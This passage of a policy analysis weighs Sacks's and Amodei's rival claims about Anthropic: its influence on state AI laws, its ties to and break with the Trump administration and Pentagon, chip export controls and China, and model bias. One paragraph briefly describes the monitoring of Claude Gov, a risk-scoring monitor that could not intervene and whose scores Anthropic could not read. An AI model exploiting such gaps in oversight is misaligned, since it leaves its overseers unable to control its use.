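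In July Brennen was still unsure how the administration would respond to the new laws. In August the law firm Epstein Becker Green told clients in *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* that Congress was unlikely to override the states soon, and advised them to plan for 50 different sets of rules.

### Anthropic's campaign in the states

In the meantime, Anthropic had become much more active. Amodei wrote that the passage of SB 53 let the company push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that Anthropic played a key part in passing the Illinois audit law, which he called the strongest in the country. Republicans control four of those six states, which does not fit Sacks's description of Anthropic as working through Democratic states.

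Anthropic had little success outside Illinois. In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* listed only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted laws to oversee frontier models. Connecticut, which is not on Amodei's list, had adopted one part of the California model, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers. None of the five states where he says Anthropic pushed for something stronger than SB 53 had passed it. Counting Illinois, Anthropic succeeded in one state out of six, which suggests that it lacked the power to start a regulatory frenzy.

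Even the Illinois bill had OpenAI's endorsement as well as Anthropic's before the legislature passed it in May 2026, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). Because both companies supported the bill, it is hard to say how much either one influenced its passage. OpenAI's support may even have mattered more, if Amodei was right in 2024 that a bill's chances depend on whether the companies most likely to oppose it can tolerate it.

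Anthropic's own preferences are clearer in Massachusetts, where it broke with Google and OpenAI over a proposal in the state Senate. The proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, three times as often as Illinois requires. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that the proposal could set a new standard for AI regulation. If it passes in that form despite Google and OpenAI's opposition, Sacks would have a much better example of Anthropic's influence on state laws than any he had in 2025.

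Sacks's allies can already point to some overlap between the most active states and the places where Anthropic has worked. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that has long opposed such laws, named California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York among the states that did most to advance AI "guardrails" in 2026. Anthropic was active in three of the four. But those states have large technology industries and Democratic legislatures, and would probably have been among the first to regulate AI whatever Anthropic did. California in particular passed far more than rules for frontier AI. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes bills that year on employers, advertisers, health care providers and attorneys.

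### The money on both sides

Leading the Future, the best-funded political group in this fight, opposes the kind of state laws that Anthropic supports. It is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025, two months before Sacks's post, with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI president Greg Brockman.

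Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei says in his December post that Anthropic paid for efforts to counter Leading the Future. The $20 million was a fifth of Leading the Future's initial funding, although both groups could raise more later.

None of this can explain the laws of 2025, because Anthropic made the donation four months after Sacks accused it. Its reported lobbying spending is not much evidence either, because the $910,000 it reported for the second quarter of 2025 was for federal lobbying, and those disclosures do not cover work in state capitals. By Amodei's account, much of that work was private anyway. He wrote that for every article he published in a major newspaper, he was doing many similar things behind the scenes that took just as much of his time.

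### Two accounts for two audiences

Amodei wrote his December post to answer Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had criticised the leaked federal bill in October. Bullock now wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about safety legislation but that it was time to judge the company by its actions, according to *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn).

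In October 2025 Amodei was answering people who thought Anthropic had done too much, which gave him a reason to play down the company's role. In 2026 he was trying to convince people who thought it had done too little, so he had a reason to play it up. The table shows what he disclosed on each occasion and when the events themselves happened.

| What Anthropic did | October 2025 statement | December 2026 post | Before Sacks's accusation? |
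|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote parts of SB 1047 and lobbied the governor | Not mentioned | Described at length | Yes |
| Supplied a stronger draft that fed into SB 53 | Mentioned only an early version of the exemption | Yes | Yes |
| Fought federal attempts to override state laws | Mentioned the moratorium | Described several attempts and a large effort | Partly |
| Pushed stronger bills in five other states | Not mentioned | Yes | No, or hardly at all |
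| Helped pass the Illinois law | Not mentioned | Yes | No |
| Funded opponents of Leading the Future | Not mentioned | Yes | No |

Amodei's 2025 statement was accurate about which laws Anthropic had helped to pass, since SB 53 was the only state AI safety law among them. But the company had also been drafting text for California's legislators since 2024, and Amodei did much of the writing. A reader of the statement would have thought that Anthropic had merely supported someone else's bill. Amodei could have mentioned the drafting without conceding Sacks's point, because Anthropic had asked for lighter rules in SB 1047.

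The later account is also harder to verify. Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 and the Illinois bill, and it sought changes to SB 1047 in its 2024 letters. But Amodei is the main source for how much the company's private work mattered, and legislators and advocacy groups who worked on the same bills might assign credit differently.

Many people who read the post on X took it as a confession. It had almost 1.9 million views within about a day, according to Wallstreetcn. One user, Alexey Fateev, asked why the head of a private AI company was personally drafting American laws, and accused Amodei of seeking control over who may develop AI. It is reasonable to worry about a company having this kind of access, even when it is asking for rules on itself. But Sacks's claim was that Anthropic had caused the wave of state laws, and for that claim the size of its effort matters less than the results.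 By the end of 2026, Anthropic had played a part in two laws out of more than 250.

Amodei confirmed one part of Sacks's story. He wrote that some parts of the government had been hostile to Anthropic partly because of its push for state laws and willingness to fight for them.

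## Was Anthropic as close to the Trump administration as Amodei said?

In his October 2025 statement, Amodei described a much warmer relationship with the government than he did in December 2026. The facts he cited were mostly accurate, and they show that federal agencies wanted Claude. But the same agencies were buying from his competitors on similar terms, and some had started using Claude under President Biden.

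### Contracts and clearances

Amodei called the defence award a "$200 million agreement", which made it sound larger than it was. In July 2025 Anthropic had announced a ceiling of $200 million for two years of prototype work, so the Pentagon could spend far less. The full amount would have been $100 million a year, about 1.4% of the annualized revenue Amodei reported in the same statement. Google, OpenAI and xAI received contracts with the same ceiling, according to The Washington Times (2025). The award shows that the Pentagon did not regard Anthropic as an enemy that summer, but not that it preferred Anthropic to other companies.

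Anthropic's offer cost each civilian agency $1 for one year, MeriTalk reported, and OpenAI had made a similar deal for ChatGPT a week earlier. A company that nearly gives its product away is usually hoping for paying customers later, so the offer is better evidence that Anthropic wanted the government's business than that the government felt close to Anthropic. Still, the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for federal agencies, welcomed the deal, describing it in its announcement as direct support for Trump's AI Action Plan (GSA, 2025).

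Claude's use on classified networks is stronger evidence, because it required the government to trust the company. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard one of Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon, described this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version Anthropic built for national security. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance for its facilities. In June 2025 federal officials also cleared Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified work.

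All of this supports Amodei's claim that Anthropic works "directly with the federal government", but an official can trust a supplier without agreeing with its views on regulation.

### The AI Action Plan and the White House events

In its July 2025 response to the AI Action Plan, Anthropic praised the plan's support for research into how models work and how to control them, its retraining programmes for displaced workers, and its backing for the federal office that tests frontier models for national security risks. The company also endorsed a proposal to search for federal regulations that impede AI innovation, which it said matched its own priorities. That endorsement fits poorly with Sacks's allegation that Anthropic had positioned itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration".

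In the same response, Anthropic made three objections. It wanted the government to require developers to report publicly on their safety testing, and "would have liked to see the report do more on this topic". It still opposed blocking state laws if Congress failed to act. It was also concerned about the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China. These were the main policies Amodei and Sacks disagreed about. Anthropic agreed with the administration about energy, research and government use of AI, where the plan would help any large AI company, but disagreed about most of the rules that would constrain such companies.

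The events he listed are weaker evidence. He had spoken with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania, Anthropic's chief product officer had attended a White House event on health care, and another executive had gone to a meeting on AI education. Many other companies also sent executives to such events, partly to be seen there. The claim that Amodei's conversation with Trump was "good" rests on his own account. He had also missed the September White House dinner for technology executives, which he left off the list.

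### Signs of distance

Amodei had supported Kamala Harris and likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". The remark is better evidence of his opinion of Trump than of how he ran Anthropic, which later worked for Trump's Pentagon and praised his AI plan. Still, a White House adviser could reasonably conclude that Amodei was a political opponent.

On hiring, Amodei and his critics were partly talking about different things. Amodei was right that Anthropic hired from both parties, but people around Trump were angry about three particular hires who had worked on AI policy for Biden. Hiring an equal number of Republicans would not have removed that objection. But the three hires do not prove that Anthropic was hostile to the administration, since many of the people a company could hire for recent experience in AI policy got it under Biden.

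The limits on how agencies could use Claude mattered more in the end. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets by themselves.

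The policy was only contractual. Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the two prohibitions. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not read the scores.

The government's lawyers also brought up a dispute with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 the agency had used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that anyone had caused it deliberately.

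Anthropic had these limits while the Pentagon was using Claude Gov and awarding the $200 million agreement, so in October 2025 they were poor evidence that the company was resisting Trump. They became a serious problem when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove them.

### The break with the Pentagon

The Pentagon made that request in the autumn of 2025, when it was planning to put Claude on a new internal platform called GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Lin did not give the exact date, so the demand may have come shortly before or after Amodei's statement. If it came before, Amodei was advertising the company's work for the Pentagon while already disagreeing with the Pentagon over the terms.

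Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on technical grounds, because he thought Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill the wrong people. His objection to surveillance was that AI could collect and combine information about Americans in ways that existing law had not anticipated, so requiring surveillance to be lawful would not protect them much. He argued both points by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, from December to March, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

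Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, thought the military should decide how to use its tools within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. On 9 January 2026 he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Michael was also worried that Claude might stop working at a bad moment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation.

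Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to do national security work. The two threats conflicted, since one implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the other that the military could not do without it.

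Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on his social network, Truth Social, and told every federal agency to stop using its products. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out.

Hegseth then announced Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk and barred companies that worked for the military from doing any business with it. The law on supply-chain risks is meant for suppliers that someone might use to spy on or sabotage government systems. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) noted that the government had never applied the label to an American company.

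The contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. The company told the court that cancellations could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars because many of its business customers also supply the military, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both suits on 9 March.

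| | Designation under the defence procurement law | Designation under the 2018 supply-chain law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| First ruling | Judge blocked it on 26 March | Judges refused to pause it on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld, 2–1, on 25 September |
| Did the government retaliate for Anthropic's views? | Yes | No |
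| Position in late 2026 | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Lin ruled on the designation and also on Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. She concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising officials, and that this violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

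Lin's main evidence was how officials had behaved. Immediately after the designation, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic, and one message read "we are very close here". Months later, the government was discussing work with the company on its Mythos model in sensitive areas. Lin thought nobody would do this with a company they feared might sabotage them. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

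The Washington judges ruled only on the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its own supply chain. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do its job, whatever their motive. Anthropic said it had no hidden way to switch Claude off. The majority answered that the company still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old version forever.

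Karen Henderson, the dissenting judge, thought the law was about deliberate subversion, since it uses the word "manipulate" alongside words like "sabotage". She argued that a supplier that openly states its conditions is not doing that. She warned that on the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with how Lin had applied the narrower procurement law. On free speech, Katsas could explain the Pentagon's decision to stop buying Claude by the contract term Anthropic had refused. Lin also had to explain why agencies with no role in warfare must stop using Claude, and why a company that sells uniforms to the army could not use it for its accounts. The refused term explains those measures much less well.

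The Pentagon has a serious argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. A commander planning an operation would want to know in advance that the software will work. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but not a reason to stop other agencies from using Claude.

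Anthropic's supporters in the Washington case included retired military officers, the libertarian Cato Institute and employees of OpenAI and Google. TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, two trade groups that had opposed SB 53, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They presumably thought a law that lets the Pentagon blacklist a supplier over a contract term could hurt their own members.

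Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Lin's ruling lifted the government-wide ban, while the Washington ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to hear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court had reversed rulings by panels of its judges that favoured the executive branch.

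### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

While both cases were under way, another department, Commerce, used its powers over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. This happened on 12 June 2026, three days after the company launched Claude Fable 5. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

Officials were worried about other companies' models as well as Anthropic's. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. An October 2026 article in Lawfare described the outcome as a licensing system in practice, even though Trump's June order on AI testing had disclaimed any intention to create one. Still, Anthropic was the only developer that the government forced to withdraw models that month, which makes this look like a second attack on the company. The government may have treated Anthropic more harshly out of hostility, because it feared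 Anthropic's models more, or because OpenAI had not yet released its own.

Sacks is hard to blame for the withdrawal, because he had left his White House post by then and had recently objected to a 90-day government review of new models. The order, which took two models off the market for 19 days, was closer to the kind of control he opposed than to the policy he wanted.

### Was the hostility already there in October 2025?

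Anthropic may already have been in trouble with the administration when Amodei wrote his statement, and he may have played this down. The company's lobbying against the moratorium had angered people around Trump. The Greek Courier's *Donald Trump goes nuclear on Anthropic* (2026) said the White House "long had" Amodei in its crosshairs. When Trump denounced the company in February, he used the word "woke", as Sacks had in October, although the dispute was about weapons and surveillance. Amodei later blamed some of the hostility on the push for state laws that Sacks had attacked.

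The other reading is that the Pentagon dispute had separate causes. Different officials handled it, and they were arguing about a contract clause that Hegseth wanted from every AI supplier. The contracts that Amodei listed were all in effect in October 2025. Lin found that the Pentagon had identified no supply-chain risk in Anthropic before 2 March 2026. Even Sacks had pointed to the White House's recent approval of the Claude app. The Washington judges ruled that the Pentagon had not excluded Anthropic for supporting AI regulation. Lin did find retaliation, but mainly for Anthropic's criticism of the Pentagon's demands, most of which came after October.

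The ultimatum supports the second reading. Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic could avoid the designation by accepting one clause. He did not ask the company to stop supporting SB 53, dismiss former Biden officials or apologise for Amodei's remarks about Trump. If Anthropic had agreed, it would apparently have kept working with the Pentagon with those complaints unresolved.

But the clause does not explain why the government punished the refusal so severely. A buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms normally buys from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. Trump instead tried to remove Anthropic from the whole government, and his language had more to do with the company's politics than with its contract. The resentment Sacks had voiced in October probably did not start the dispute, but it is a likely reason so few people in the White House tried to contain it.

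Amodei's statement accurately described the government's dealings with Anthropic at the time, but it was misleading about how secure they were. He wrote that Anthropic and the administration "want the same thing", and most of his evidence was that federal agencies were using Claude. Four months later, officials who still admired Claude were ordering those agencies to stop using it.

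## Do state AI laws or chip sales do more to help China?

Sacks and Amodei both wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Sacks thought state AI laws would slow American developers, and Amodei thought chip exports would speed up Chinese ones. Both could be right, so it helps to compare how much each policy would shorten the American lead.

### How a state law could slow an American developer

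In January 2026 Sacks told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that "1,200 different AI laws in the states" could lose America the race, according to Fortune (2026). State legislators introduced about 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and 144 of them became law.

Andreessen's firm, a16z, argues that developers spend money and staff time complying with conflicting laws, which makes their products worse. It says customers then buy AI from other countries, perhaps China, where DeepSeek has shown that good alternatives exist. A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that Chinese companies work under one national set of rules. Both argue that large companies can bear the cost of compliance but startups cannot. That may be true, but it weakens the argument about China, because large companies build most of the models that keep America ahead.

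Compliance costs those companies little. The $4 million a year assumed earlier for SB 53's heavier duties would buy a large developer 1.6 million chip-hours, or 50 hours on the 32,000-chip cluster in the earlier training example. If the developer paid for compliance entirely by training less, it would lose about two days of training a year.

A law can also cause delay by making a developer wait for permission, which would matter much more. SB 53 has no such step.

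There is no documented case of a state law delaying an American frontier model. This evidence is limited, because SB 53 was the only state frontier law in force in 2026 and a company might not announce that its lawyers had held up a release. But the delays that became public had other causes. The federal government took Anthropic's two best models off the market for 19 days, and Anthropic chose to postpone training its next model.

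Sacks has also blamed policies other than state AI laws for hurting America in the AI race. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3, which beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (programming the parts of a website that users see). "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He pointed to bans on new data centres and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, a reply to a similar post, Marcus agreed that China was catching up but said too much AI regulation in America was not the reason. He also questioned the race itself and wanted Washington to consider working with China.

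Data-centre bans are a better example for Sacks than SB 53, because a developer without enough computing power cannot train a bigger model, even if the paperwork is light. If many states adopted such bans, they could slow American AI the way export controls slow Chinese AI. Amodei would agree, since Anthropic had asked for faster data-centre permits.

Sacks's point about approval is a serious objection to Amodei's later proposals. In June 2026, Sacks said that America was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that an FDA-like agency could make it lose the race, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. The 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's November proposals could use up a large part of that lead.

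### How chip supply limits Chinese models

Amodei explained his reasoning in 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He argued that export controls had not failed, though some people had concluded otherwise after DeepSeek surprised Washington with a strong, cheap model. He said the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, but at any moment the developer with more chips could still make the better model.

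Amodei's figures allow a rough estimate of how far a chip shortage would set a company back. If a model costs $1 billion to train this year, an equally good one should cost $250 million next year. A company that always had a quarter as many chips as its rivals would therefore stay about a year behind, and one with a sixteenth as many would stay about two years behind. Amodei also said that spending on models was rising about tenfold a year, so a company whose chip supply stayed flat would keep falling further behind.

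He conceded that DeepSeek had obtained some chips by smuggling or otherwise getting around the controls. But he expected the leading American companies to need millions of chips each, and thought it would be very hard to smuggle that many.

Chips also limit how much people can use a model once a company has trained it. To produce each word, a chip has to read much of the model from its memory. Suppose it must read 40 gigabytes per word. A chip that reads 4,000 gigabytes a second can then produce 100 words a second for one user, while a chip that calculates twice as fast but reads half as fast produces only 50. Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so reading speed has become more important.

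Anthropic used this argument in July 2025 against letting Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China. Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, already made chips with more raw computing power than the H20. But no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast it reads data from memory), and Huawei was struggling to make enough chips of any kind.

### Would exports keep China dependent on American chips?

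Sacks and Nvidia thought a ban on chip sales to China would backfire. Engineers write software for the chips they have, so Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips have a reason to keep buying them. If Nvidia cannot sell there, Huawei gets those customers and can spend the revenue on better chips, eventually competing with Nvidia in other countries. Jensen Huang said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Sacks told Axios that America would win the AI race if it kept to Trump's vision, which he described in part as "pro-export".

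Amodei conceded to the Council on Foreign Relations that export controls might have the effect of "stimulating China". He estimated that Nvidia was about four years ahead of Huawei and expected the gap to close over ten or twenty years. He thought the next ten years would be decisive because whoever led in AI during that time would dominate militarily and economically.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how soon AI becomes that powerful. If that happens within a few years, as Amodei expects, the computing power China has now matters more than Huawei's sales in 2035. Sacks expects more gradual progress, which makes long-term market share more valuable.

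The Chinese market has since moved in the direction Sacks feared. Nvidia's share of data-centre AI chip sales there fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to research firm IDC's figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) puts the underlying shipments at 678,000 Nvidia chips, down 44% in a year, and 572,000 Huawei chips, up 86%.

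But chip counts overstate Huawei's output, because each of its chips is less powerful than Nvidia's. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated for Epoch AI that Huawei would produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. On that estimate, Nvidia could match Huawei's entire output by selling China 4% of its own. Somala and Bye thought Huawei would improve a great deal by 2030 but was unlikely to catch up, because export controls restrict what it most needs in order to expand. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, found that Chinese chips had taken more than half of the home market but had not displaced Nvidia in training the most advanced models.

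### The H200 and Beijing's refusal

After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 calculates more than six times as fast as the H20. Until then, the Commerce Department had refused such exports by default. From 15 January 2026 it considered each application separately, and it required exporters to certify that American buyers had enough chips and that a third party in the United States had tested the exports, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

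The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and collected a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from this generation in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned on 12 November, announced five days later, without giving a reason, that Nvidia had stopped these sales.

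Beijing had also been limiting these imports to make Chinese companies less dependent on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November because China had not approved large-scale imports. That many chips could complete about 18 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each in 90 days. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000, enough to complete one such run in nine to ten months.

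These events count against both arguments. Even when Washington allowed the sales, China refused to become as dependent on American chips as Sacks and Nvidia had hoped. Anthropic had predicted this in July 2025, writing that American exports would not divert China from its "quest for self-reliance". But Beijing's refusal also meant that fewer H200s went into Chinese data centres than Amodei had feared. The stored chips show how much computing power China could have gained under the policy if it had accepted them.

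### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could use the chips without importing them by renting time on them in other countries. They may also have bought some through foreign subsidiaries. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide chip licensing system issued in Biden's last days in office and supported by Amodei. Quartz (2026) reported that this decision may have let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia acquire Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence. A year after the decision, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance telling exporters that sales to such subsidiaries did need a licence (BIS, 2026).

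The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 for a bill against renting chips remotely, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. In November 2026 the administration acted on the problem with a new rule, which BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed.

Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H200s. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten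 years on 750 H200s. Data centres that share resources count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between connected sites. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

Faisal (2026) explains in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* that Moonshot is especially vulnerable because it rents its training computers and prefers foreign providers. Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases, and it expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. The forecast assumes a complete loss of access, which had not happened by early December.

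The same report gives a reason for caution, since a shortage of chips can push developers to use them more efficiently. Z.AI, a rival Chinese company, had fallen behind schedule with a model of about 3 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It then released one with 750 billion that, by its own assessment, performs as well as models around three or four times the size.

The table compares these estimates with the delays that regulation has caused or might cause.

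| Cause | Whom it delays | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, if a large developer trains less to pay for it | American developers | About two days a year | Illustrative calculation |
| Federal withdrawal of two Anthropic models | Anthropic | 19 days | It happened in June 2026 |
| Amodei's proposed wait before using a new model for research | American frontier developers | 60 to 90 days per model | Proposal of November 2026 |
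| Complete loss of overseas chips | Moonshot | Six months or more per major release | Company forecast from unnamed sources |

Even if Moonshot's forecast is several times too high, chip sales would have a far larger effect than SB 53. The evidence favours Amodei on the comparison he made in October 2025, between chips and one state law, but not if chips are compared with a licensing system that delays every new model for months.

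Kimi K3's release fits this conclusion better than Sacks's. Moonshot released the model while Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad with few limits, and before the New York and Illinois laws took effect.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers

Amodei offered Anthropic's sales policy as proof that the company would give up money to keep AI from China. Anthropic already barred customers in China, but some Chinese companies got around this through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to companies controlled by owners in a barred country, wherever the companies operate. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), this includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a barred country.

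A startup in Dubai could not use Claude if Alibaba owned 60% of it through a wholly owned Singapore holding company. A startup with a 30% Chinese shareholder would pass the ownership test, but Anthropic could still refuse it if the shareholder controlled it in some other way, because the policy gives majority ownership as one example of control.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic was the "only frontier AI company" to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled firms. That is accurate if he meant a public rule based on ownership. An observer in the Daily Tribune (2025) called it the first "formal, public prohibition of this kind" by a major American AI company. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China either, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), but Anthropic also refused Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad.

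An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). If that meant $200 million a year, it was about 3% of the $7 billion annualized revenue in Amodei's statement. Anthropic gave up a meaningful sum, but it was growing so quickly that it could make up the loss within weeks.

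### Who benefits from holding China back?

Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the ban. It warned in its announcement that Chinese companies could use its models for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, and then "compete globally" with American companies. Such competition could look like Kimi K3, which outranked Claude Opus 4.8 in one broad comparison at roughly 40% lower cost. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards against distillation contributed to Z.AI's delay. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described simultaneous pressure on Chinese developers from the US government and American AI companies.

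Export controls can also make computing cheaper for American buyers. After the November rule, data centres in Asia began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% from the end of October, to $7.19, according to an index cited by The Business Times. Other factors may have contributed, but a company that leases as much computing as Anthropic gains from any lasting drop in price.

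Nvidia had the opposite interest, and Huang lobbied for months before the administration relaxed the H200 rules. Lighter state rules would help the startups in which Sacks had kept stakes, but chip exports could hurt them by making computing power scarcer in the United States, so his support for exports is harder to explain by his investments.

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had supported chip export controls for several years, since before DeepSeek's success, which he described as the first time a Chinese company had matched the engineering of the leading American companies. By his account, his support began before he had a commercial motive to limit Chinese competition, though that motive may have strengthened it since.

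## Are Anthropic's models politically biased?

When Sacks accused Anthropic of trying to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states, Amodei replied that the data contradicted claims that its models were "uniquely politically biased". Sacks had not called the bias unique in his post about "Woke AI". The word made the charge much easier to refute, because it would be false if even one rival's models were equally biased.

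### The federal order on "woke AI"

The accusation could cost Anthropic business, because Trump had recently made political neutrality a condition of selling AI to the government. His executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. Models should answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty, and they should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The order's examples of bias include a model that changed the race of the Founding Fathers in pictures.

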